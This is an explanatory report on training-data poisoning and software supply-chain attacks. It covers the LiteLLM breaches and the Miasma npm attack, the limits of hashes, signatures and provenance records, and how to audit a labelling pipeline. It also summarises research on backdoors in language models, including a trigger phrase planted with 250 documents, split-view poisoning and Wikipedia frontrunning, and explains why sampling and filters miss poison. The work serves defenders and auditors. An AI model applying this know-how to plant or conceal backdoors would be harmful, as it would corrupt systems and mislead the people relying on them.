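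Mercor used a tool whose makers used a scanner. A developer buying data from Mercor could have checked its contracts and staff screening without learning anything about that scanner. Supplier questionnaires rarely cover the software used by the makers of a supplier's tools.

LiteLLM responded quickly and, on paper, thoroughly. Within three days it had replaced the affected keys and others close to them, paused releases and begun to separate the steps of its build system. It also promised credentials that would expire soon after use. By the autumn, only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish a release, according to *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

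### The allegations against Delve

LiteLLM was also replacing its security certifications, which it had obtained with the help of Delve, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work. By the end of March, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver had accused Delve of faking evidence. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that customers received records of board meetings, tests and processes that had never taken place, and that Delve produced auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed whatever they received. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may hold reports that don't reflect real testing, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

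Delve denied the claims. It said it doesn't issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The accusations come from an anonymous source and don't establish that any evidence about LiteLLM was false. They concern compliance paperwork, not the March attack. Mercor was not a Delve customer.

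Whoever is right about Delve, signed minutes alone don't show that a security meeting took place. Buying a template for the minutes is normal and useful, but if a company signs it without holding the meeting, it becomes false evidence that looks the same as a real record. An auditor needs records that people made while doing the work, such as the calendar invitation, the messages sent afterwards or the system change people agreed on at the meeting. These are harder to produce in bulk the week before an audit.

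Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that customers reading a report also ask when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It adds that a record of no incidents at dozens of organisations should make readers curious.

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would recertify with Vanta, another compliance company. Dholakia wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM was also looking for independent auditors to verify the results.

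### The key that nobody revoked

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where the company ran AI agents that proposed changes to its code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the company soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, which would have stopped them working, but nobody revoked the master key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), published by the security news site The Record, also reports that the key was not revoked.

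Removing the file fixed the visible mistake, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. People also have a reason to delay revoking a key, because doing so breaks whatever legitimately depends on it. According to Prior's *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026*, his company, Octopus, used to email the owner when a partner's scan found one of its keys in a public repository, which left time for an attacker to act first. Octopus decided to disable such keys automatically from 2026, and warned that this would disrupt the people using them.

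LiteLLM's master key was more dangerous than it looked because the platform stored a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token allowed full control of every repository, although the agents only needed to propose changes.

In August, at least one other organisation turned out to have the same problem as LiteLLM. Two security firms had examined the credentials stolen in March, which came from more than 2,500 organisations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found that they still worked nearly five months after the theft, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

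On 8 September, LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced a new SOC 2 Type II report, validated by an independent auditor. By then, the exposed key had been live for 104 days. The auditor could have missed it without making a mistake. The announcement doesn't say what period the report covers, and that period may have ended before May. The scope may also have excluded an experimental platform, or the auditor may have sampled other keys. Even if every statement in the report is true, a customer who took it as proof that LiteLLM had revoked its exposed keys would have been wrong.

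A more ordinary failure to act on a warning occurred the same month. A fault in LiteLLM's software caused outages at a large customer between 7 and 9 September. LiteLLM later disclosed that, three days before it declared the faulty version stable, someone had filed a ticket that correctly identified a problem in the same part of the code. Engineers had written a fix but put it only in the next version.

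On 10 October an attacker used the key from May to enter the agent platform and took the owner's token. The attacker then obtained the tokens of two more engineers by adding code to internal repositories that made the build system expose its secrets.

LiteLLM's release controls initially blocked the attacker's attempt to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository, because the company strictly limited who could approve such changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. A release also normally needed approval from the special account in the office, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to ship fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

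Jensen and Wang point out that even without the exception, the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. On that account, the exception made the attack harder to notice, but the main weakness was that the token had too many permissions and was accessible through a key that should have stopped working in May.

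The pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version on 21 October, as it would any other release. Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours, the attacker was trying stolen logins to Amazon's cloud service.

LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), published the day after the attack, reports that the company suspected a recently patched vulnerability and believed the attacker had found the tokens in a log. The investigation later traced the attack to the key. An auditor who relied on the first explanation would have checked whether the company installed its patches and might never have asked about revocation.

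Zeabur, a small hosting company, made a similar mistake. It replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed its administrators' tokens, which had no expiry date and hadn't changed since January 2024 (Heaton, 2026, *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*). Attackers broke in on 14 and 15 October with the company's own leaked credentials and read about 3.2 million customer settings of the kind that often hold keys. A record of the August replacement could have been genuine, with a ticket for every credential on the list, and still have left out the administrators' tokens, which were the ones that mattered.

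### Theft and alteration

The LiteLLM attackers stole credentials, and the attackers at Mercor apparently stole data. No account of these attacks reports that anyone altered training data or describes a search for alterations, such as comparing Mercor's datasets with copies made before the breach. The closest thing to a denial comes from another company, Fireworks AI. After detecting an intruder in October, it said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or customers' queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

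The lack of reports is weaker evidence against data alteration than it would be against theft. Thieves tend to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, publishing samples or running up bills on stolen accounts. Someone who changes a few hundred labels has no reason to do any of these things. Still, the attacks reported in 2026 had financial motives, and attackers of this sort gain little from poisoning a dataset. Infobae reports that in two cases traced by Wiz, criminals used stolen keys to run AI models at the victims' expense, which would have cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

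The incidents therefore can't show how often poisoning happens, but they do show how an outsider could get access that would make it possible, at companies whose written controls should have prevented it. Poisoning a dataset requires write access, and the token at LiteLLM allowed writing as well as reading. A similar token at a company that keeps its training data in repositories would let an attacker edit the data under the owner's name.

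### What machine learning teams have said about poisoning

Interviews with the people who build models predate these incidents, and most of what they describe predates the current generation of AI systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. The organisations named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most, yet 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. So the problem at that time was less that organisations failed to carry out their written controls than that they had no controls against a threat they knew about.

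Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, asked 21 data scientists and data engineers why real projects so seldom used defences against attacks on models. They found little institutional motivation or training, difficulty in judging how much risk a project faced, and organisational goals that favoured other work. Those competing goals resemble the lender's Monday deadline. If managers reward a team for delivering models, relabelling takes time away from the work they reward, and a stricter rule won't change that unless somebody pays for the time relabelling takes.

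Both samples are small, and neither study shows what share of teams check for poisoned data in 2026. Interviews also have the same weakness as the audit evidence they might replace, because people describe what they believe they do or think they ought to do. A data scientist who sincerely reports that her team reviews new data may not know that the reviews stopped in April.

### Measuring the gap

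An auditor can avoid relying on descriptions of the pipeline by tracing one dataset through it. She starts with a fraud classifier that the lender released in June and asks for the record of its training run, the list of files the run read, the script that produced each file and the original delivery from the labelling firm. She asks for records that the systems made at the time, because a diagram or summary would only show what people believe the pipeline does. The list of files includes the fraud team's spreadsheet, which isn't in the January diagram, so within an afternoon she has found an undocumented source of labels.

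She should then trace the data forward, because working backwards from the model finds inputs that the document omits but can't find rows that disappeared before training. She can take 20 transactions from the firm's delivery and look up their labels at each later stage to see whether anything dropped or changed them. One dataset can prove that the document is wrong, but it can't show how often the pipeline departs from it.

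Comparing access logs with the approved list takes more data but less time. Suppose the list has 12 people who may change labels, and the storage log shows that 15 accounts changed them between January and June. One of the extra accounts belongs to an engineer who moved to another team in February, one runs the April script, and one is a login that several contractors share. The auditor should also look for people on the list who never changed a label, because their accounts add risk without any benefit.

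The comparison can't expose a thief who uses an approved person's account, and an attacker with enough access can remove the evidence. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM, in an early account, said the October attacker had used a third engineer's account to delete the build system's records. The auditor should therefore ask whether the people whose actions are logged can also edit the log. She should also check what the log stores, because in March LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could copy customers' keys into its logs in readable form, where anyone allowed to see the logs could take them.

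The software may not enforce even a correct list. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, found by the security firm Check Point, that let users with minimal privileges reach administrator functions. Check Point advised confirming that users with limited roles really are limited. At the lender, the auditor could test this by logging in with an account that should only be able to read labels and trying to change one in a copy of the data.

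**Timing the revocation of an exposed key** requires two dates, when someone noticed the exposure and when the key stopped working. The second date must come from the system that accepts the key, because a closed ticket may record only that someone intended to revoke it. With the owner's permission, the auditor can try the old key, as Beaumont did. LiteLLM's accounts of the two attacks on it include enough times to measure several intervals.

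| What lasted | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages on PyPI, March | 24 March, 10:39 UTC | PyPI's quarantine | About 40 minutes |
| Exposed key before its use in the attack | 27 May | 10 October | 136 days |
| Attacker's access before the release | 10 October | 21 October | 11 days |
| Malicious package on PyPI, October | 11:39 UTC | 13:23 UTC | 104 minutes |
| Malicious container images, October | 11:46 UTC | 14:20 UTC | 154 minutes |

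The company reacted within hours on the day, but anyone who had copied the neglected key had been able to use it for more than four months. The average revocation time can hide such a delay. If a company revoked nine exposed keys in two hours each and forgot the tenth, the average over completed revocations would be two hours, because the tenth key has no end date and isn't counted. The auditor should ask for a list of all exposed keys, revoked or not, and report the oldest one that still works.

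The table also shows why it helps to ask staff to carry out a procedure instead of describing it. In October the malicious container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package. Jensen and Wang explain that the team had to wake the people with access to the place where it published the images. A written instruction to remove the images might have been accurate, but a drill at an inconvenient hour would have shown that nobody on duty could do it.

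A customer can sometimes run such a test on a supplier from outside. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting AI models. Each prompt contained a unique link or a decoy login, so any use of one proved that someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that some of the leaked prompts were sent with a setting called Zero Data Retention. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that one host, Novita, admitted that a routing error had sent some requests to another company's service for more than five months. A host unaware of such an error could have given an honest but incorrect answer about it on a questionnaire. The lender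 could similarly test its labelling firm's promises by sending some transactions twice and checking whether two different people had labelled them.

At the lender, the auditor asks the analysts to do a week's relabelling while she watches. They will probably do it well, since people take more care when observed, so she shouldn't treat the result as typical. But she learns how long the work takes. If a full sample needs 125 hours and the team's timesheets show 25 in most weeks, the signed tickets can't all be right.

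With one database query, she can then count the labels that analysts actually entered in each of the 26 weeks. Suppose they completed all 15,000 in each of eight weeks, 3,000 in each of 14 weeks and none in the remaining four. For poison that arrives in a week chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes a false label is about 54%, not the 95% implied by the rule. If she checked only five weeks, as auditors often do with tickets, she would have a 40% chance of missing all four empty weeks.

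The 54% may still be too optimistic, because it applies only if the attacker picks the week at random. The analysts send their disagreements to the labelling firm, so its staff can tell when none arrive. A labeller who notices that the checks lapse at the end of each quarter can wait until then to poison the data.

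## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove about training data?

The labelling firm could make its deliveries much harder to tamper with by computing a cryptographic hash of each week's file, signing it, and sending an automatic record of every step that produced the file. These checks take seconds and still run when staff are busy. But they only cover what happened to the file, and the bribed labeller entered her false labels before the file existed.

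### How each record works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one label among two million gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the firm hashes the file on Friday and the lender gets the same result from its copy on Monday, the two files are the same. The lender must get Friday's hash from somewhere an attacker can't edit, because someone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

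A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, explains that the signing tool Sigstore hashes the content and then signs the hash. The paper applies the same method to machine learning files.

Anyone with the public key can then check that someone holding the private key signed this exact file and that it hasn't changed since. They can't tell from the signature whether the signer had stolen the key, as the attackers did with LiteLLM's credentials, or whether the signer had looked at the labels before signing.

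A lineage log records the input files, script, output file, start time and initiator of each processing step. If every entry includes the hashes of its inputs and outputs, an auditor can trace a model back to the original data delivery. However, an entry proves only that a person or program logged a step. Other steps may be missing, and someone with enough access may be able to rewrite the log.

A build attestation is a signed statement, usually made by an automated system, that a named process produced a particular file. Software developers often use a format from SLSA, a framework for protecting the software supply chain. Similar tools exist for machine learning. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes one called AIBoMGen, which signs a list of datasets, settings and hashes while a model trains. If a process copies 400 false labels from a database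 into a file, the attestation is still true because it only states that the process produced the file.

| Record | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone hashed it | Whether the labels were true at that moment |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this file | Whether the signer stole the key or checked the labels |
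| Lineage log | A person or program logged the step | Whether other steps are missing |
| Build attestation | The named process made the file | Whether the process started from clean data |

Each record also covers only the files that went into it. Developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and configuration files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) identifies these unsigned files as a way to change the model's behaviour without breaking the signature. At the lender, the firm's signature wouldn't cover the fraud team's spreadsheet of corrections.

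### Poison before the hash, and after it

Suppose the same 400 false labels reach the lender's storage in two different ways.

| Time | The labeller is bribed | A thief gets into the storage |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10:00 | She enters 400 false labels | She enters true labels |
| Friday, 17:00 | The firm hashes and signs the file | The firm hashes and signs the file |
| Saturday, 02:00 | Nothing happens | The thief changes 400 labels |
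| Monday, 06:00 | The hash matches, and the lender trains on the file | The hash differs, and the lender rejects the file |

The two files on Monday could be identical byte for byte. The lender rejects the thief's file and accepts the labeller's only because the firm hashed a clean file in the first case and a poisoned one in the second.

Computing the first hash earlier makes it possible to detect changes over more of the file's history. If the lender computed it only on delivery, it would miss anything a thief had changed at the firm or in transit. The firm could even hash each label as an employee entered it, which would leave a thief almost no time to change the label beforehand, but this still wouldn't detect the false labels entered by the bribed labeller.

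### Web datasets that change after publication

Researchers had studied for years what an attacker could do with a few poisoned examples, usually assuming that the attacker could get them into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do this in practice.

In an attack that researchers called split-view poisoning, the attacker buys expired domains that lists of web addresses such as LAION-400M still link to. The researchers found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied for less than $60 a year. Older lists had a larger share of links to expired domains, which had hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, compared with 0.29% in LAION-2B-en from 2022.

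Poisoning such a small share of a dataset can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a particular image to the category they had chosen. They left the captions unchanged because someone who buys a domain controls only the images. They therefore needed images that already had suitable captions, and buying the domains that hosted them would have cost up to $1,000.

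The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded requests for the missing images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none.

The other attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Developers train models on official snapshots of the encyclopedia, not the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if an article is copied into a snapshot before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers could predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. From records of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits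 on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that a user's software can discard any download that doesn't match. This works because the attacker changes the image after the maintainer has hashed it. It assumes that the maintainer is honest and hashed the original image.

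Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot wouldn't reveal malicious text that was already in it. The researchers suggested recording articles in a random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that volunteers undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

The hash check also discards a lot of good data. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, and any of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who applied the check strictly would lose 1.8 million available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes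 a perceptual hash check.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, to check the hashes. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no such hashes.

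Publishing hashes doesn't help unless somebody compares them with the downloaded files. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. An auditor should therefore ask to see the files that the check rejected. If a fresh download of a dataset as old as Conceptual Captions 3M produced no rejected files, the check almost certainly wasn't running.

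### The valid attestations in the Miasma attack

An attack on ordinary software in June 2026 showed how a malicious file can carry a true attestation. On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. The code, known as Miasma, stole cloud keys and other credentials from machines that installed it. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code to the company's repositories. The account belonged to an employee, and the additions bypassed code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026).

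Red Hat released these packages through trusted publishing. iTnews' *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages* explains that the build system gets a short-lived token for each release, so developers don't have to store a long-lived password that someone could steal. The attackers didn't need a password because the build system published their code. Microsoft (2026) found that the malicious packages therefore carried "authentic provenance signatures". Red Hat's pipeline had built them, so a provenance check would have correctly identified their source. Red Hat's bulletin doesn't mention the provenance attestations.

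Microsoft reports that Miasma also used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of its victims' own packages with forged provenance attestations. Better checks on who can issue an attestation might stop the forgeries, but they wouldn't have stopped the original infected packages, whose attestations were genuine.

A more specific rule, to accept only packages built from reviewed code, might have kept the attackers' packages out. A build attestation can record which version of the code the build system used, and the attackers' additions had no connection to the project's reviewed history. The rule would fail if the attackers could also approve their own changes, as the October attacker at LiteLLM could approve a release.

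*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) reports that by late July, GitHub had changed npm and its build service to disrupt such attacks. But *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September, the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

The labelling firm's export program could likewise produce a true attestation that it made Friday's file from the firm's label database. Before relying on that attestation, the lender's auditor would need to know who can write to the database and what checks labels must pass before they enter it.

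### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could show an auditor a clean, signed dataset and train the model on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect this, so that a developer could convince an outside verifier that particular data had produced a particular model.

The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original. Under the proposal, the developer instead hands over the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then looks for signs that the model has just seen the data it is supposed to have seen. For each example, the verifier calculates:

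memorisation = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on this example

The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. An example's memorisation is the average loss on examples kept out of training minus the example's own loss. If that average stays at 3.2 while the loss on one training example falls from 3.2 to 3.0 between two checkpoints, the example's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it in between. One example proves little, but if most of the data the developer claims to have used between those checkpoints shows no such rise, the claim is probably false.

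The developer must also shuffle the data in an order calculated from a hash of the dataset. This makes it very hard to take a finished model and invent a dataset that appears to have produced it. If part of the run looks suspicious, the verifier can retrain that part and compare the results. Without the retraining, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation required when the verifier samples 1% of the data. In experiments mainly on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tests detected invented checkpoints and runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

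Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test the model on examples that the developer has hidden. Retraining can reveal them, as it did when Choi and colleagues added 5% of extra data to one part of a run, but the verifier has to choose the right part to retrain. A poisoner may need only modest additions to a few parts of the run, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss these. They also acknowledge that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

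Later researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this to XGBoost, a method often used on tables such as payment records. A valid proof shows that the developer has a dataset matching the commitment and that the stated training procedure turns it into the model. Even one secretly added row would invalidate the proof. For language models, *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a developer used a specific authenticated dataset, but it does not check the training procedure.

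These proofs still start from whatever dataset the developer commits to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider can freely choose or forge that dataset. The lender could validly prove that it trained its classifier on the file with 400 false labels.

ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), could be more useful to the lender's auditor. Once a developer has committed to the data and the model, an auditor can request a calculation on them and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. The auditor could ask how many gift-card frauds each labelling account had recorded, without seeing any customer's payments. An account that had handled thousands of gift-card purchases and recorded no fraud would stand out. However, the auditor would have to think of the question.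 The survey also describes the broader work on proofs of training as still at an early prototype stage.

### How many public models have these records?

Signed models were very rare at the last available count. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 (0.21%) of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, a large public hub. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion changes to ordinary software. There appears to be no comparable count for datasets.

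Some hubs have since made signing easier. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. The 2023 figure may understate how common signing has become. But a signature added at upload can't show what happened to the model or its data beforehand.

Information about training data is also scarce. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 7.1% declare a training dataset and 29.6% name the model they were based on, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). If a public dataset were found to be poisoned, most developers who had downloaded a model from Hugging Face couldn't tell from its listing whether the model was affected.

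Even when a developer signs a model, people may run a different file. Many users download a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and often comes from a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such copies. None recorded enough about the process for an outsider to rebuild the copy bit for bit and compare the two. A signature from the publisher wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored copy.

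Most of the difficulty seems to come from missing records. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed more than most and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly, after working out two settings that the publishers hadn't documented. An exact match shows that the publisher copied the original faithfully, so any backdoor in the original will also be in the copy.

### Tracing the damage

Provenance records are most useful once somebody suspects poisoning. After the Miasma attack, Red Hat used its build and dependency records to check whether any of its products contained the malicious packages. Microsoft advised other companies to search their build logs and provenance records for the affected versions.

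Suppose in July the lender notices unusual losses on gift cards. Its log shows that one labelling account recorded about 400 gift-card frauds a week until week 17 and none in weeks 18 to 26. The lineage records identify the nine weekly models trained on that account's labels, along with a credit model that another team built from the same files. Without those records, the lender might repair the fraud classifier and overlook the credit model.

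The records also make the repair practical. The lender received 18 million labels in those nine weeks, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 150,000 hours. If the suspect labelled 5,000 gift-card purchases a week, the lender can start with those 45,000, which would take 375 hours. It should also check a sample of her other labels, in case gift cards weren't her only target.

In the meantime, the lender can go back to the model from week 17. That model won't detect the newest kinds of fraud, so the lender has to weigh the losses from those against the losses on gift cards. This only works if the lender kept the old model, because a hash can confirm that a backup is the right one but can't recreate a missing file. Carlini and colleagues had this problem when they looked for past attacks on LAION-400M. Nobody had saved the original images, so they had to compare numerical summaries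 of them.

If the false labels had come through the login that several contractors share, the lender could still use the log to find the affected labels and models. But the log would contain only the account name, so the lender would have to find out some other way which contractor had used it.

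## Can inspecting the training data find the poison?

The lender's log shows who set each label, but somebody has to look at the transaction to find out whether the label is true. Inspecting the data could therefore catch false labels that hashes and signatures missed. How well it works depends on how many items are poisoned and whether they look different from the rest.

### How few poisoned documents are enough?

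Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean writing 260 million tokens. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes at half and double that ratio.

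Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size when the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model's extra clean text did almost nothing to weaken the backdoor.

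The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex ones may need more poison. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number of poisoned documents needed might also change for much larger models. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and so did simulated safety training, in which the researchers taught the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the language-switching backdoor, and in the other model 2,000 examples almost removed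 it. The researchers didn't put their models through the full training that developers carry out before release, so the experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would still be there when customers used the model.

Percentages still matter if the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The results roughly fitted a power law:

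damage ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with the model's size and how long it had trained. Because the damage depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker with this aim needs more poison for a larger dataset. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor researchers do, and they didn't measure backdoors. A developer whose model predicts clean text as well as expected has some evidence that the data wasn't corrupted on a large scale, but very little evidence that it doesn't contain 250 documents with a trigger.

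### How much would a reviewer have to read?

Suppose a dataset has N documents, k of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads n at random. The chance that any one of them is clean is 1 − k/N. The chance that all n are clean is approximately that number multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of reading at least one poisoned document ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If 250 documents out of 100 million are poisoned and a reviewer reads 10,000, she has about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read about 1.2 million. At a minute each, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year.

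If a small share of a dataset is poisoned, with k poisoned documents out of N, a reviewer has to read about 3N/k randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. If the dataset grows tenfold and the attacker still needs only 250 documents, the reviewer has to read ten times as many.

The same formula gives a much better chance of finding poison in small datasets. The fine-tuning rows here use 90 poisoned examples, the upper end of the range that the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo required.

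| Dataset | Items | Poisoned items | Items to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning set | 1,000 | 90 | About 30 |
| Medium fine-tuning set | 10,000 | 90 | About 330 |
| Large fine-tuning set | 100,000 | 90 | About 3,300 |
| The lender's weekly data | 2,000,000 | 400 | About 15,000 |
| Web text | 100,000,000 | 250 | About 1,200,000 |

One person could read 330 examples in a day, so a developer has little excuse not to read a sample of its fine-tuning data. Reading a random sample of web text, however, is nearly useless against a backdoor of this kind.

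All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned item she reads. If she recognises only one in ten, she has to read ten times as many items. Half a page of gibberish is easy to notice, but a fraudulent gift-card purchase labelled "legitimate" looks like an ordinary purchase unless she investigates it. Checking labels won't reveal clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

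An attacker can also poison a dataset by deleting items, and a reviewer who inspects the remaining data won't see what was removed. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied this kind of poisoning, so there is little evidence about how well it works.

### What do automated filters look for?

A program can check all 100 million documents. Developers of language models already filter web text to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages, and these filters might also remove poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They replaced readers' comments with poisoned text in saved copies of web pages, then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

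Only 5.5% of the pages with extracted poison survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. The filters discarded pages for being too short, too repetitive, not in English or of low quality, and most web pages with comments fail at least one of these tests. An auditor shouldn't count the missing 94.5% as detected poison, because the filters removed almost as large a share of the clean pages.

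Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the effect of gibberish and similar poison, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims written to change a model's opinions, since a good rewrite keeps the original meaning.

Other filters are designed specifically to find poison, and each relies on some difference between poisoned and clean data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, distinguish these filters from defences that limit the poison's effect during training or look for it in the finished model.

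**Word-frequency comparison** looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data. The program counts every word in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, then calculates for each word:

ratio = frequency in the suspect dataset ÷ frequency in the trusted dataset

Suppose each dataset has 5 million words. "Payment" appears 1,100 times in the suspect data and 1,000 times in the trusted data, so its ratio is 1.1. An invented trigger word appears 250 times in the suspect data and never in the trusted data. To avoid dividing by zero, the program counts it as appearing once in the trusted data, which gives a ratio of 250. The defender chooses a ratio threshold that would remove only a small share of clean items, perhaps 5%, and deletes every item that contains a word whose ratio exceeds it.

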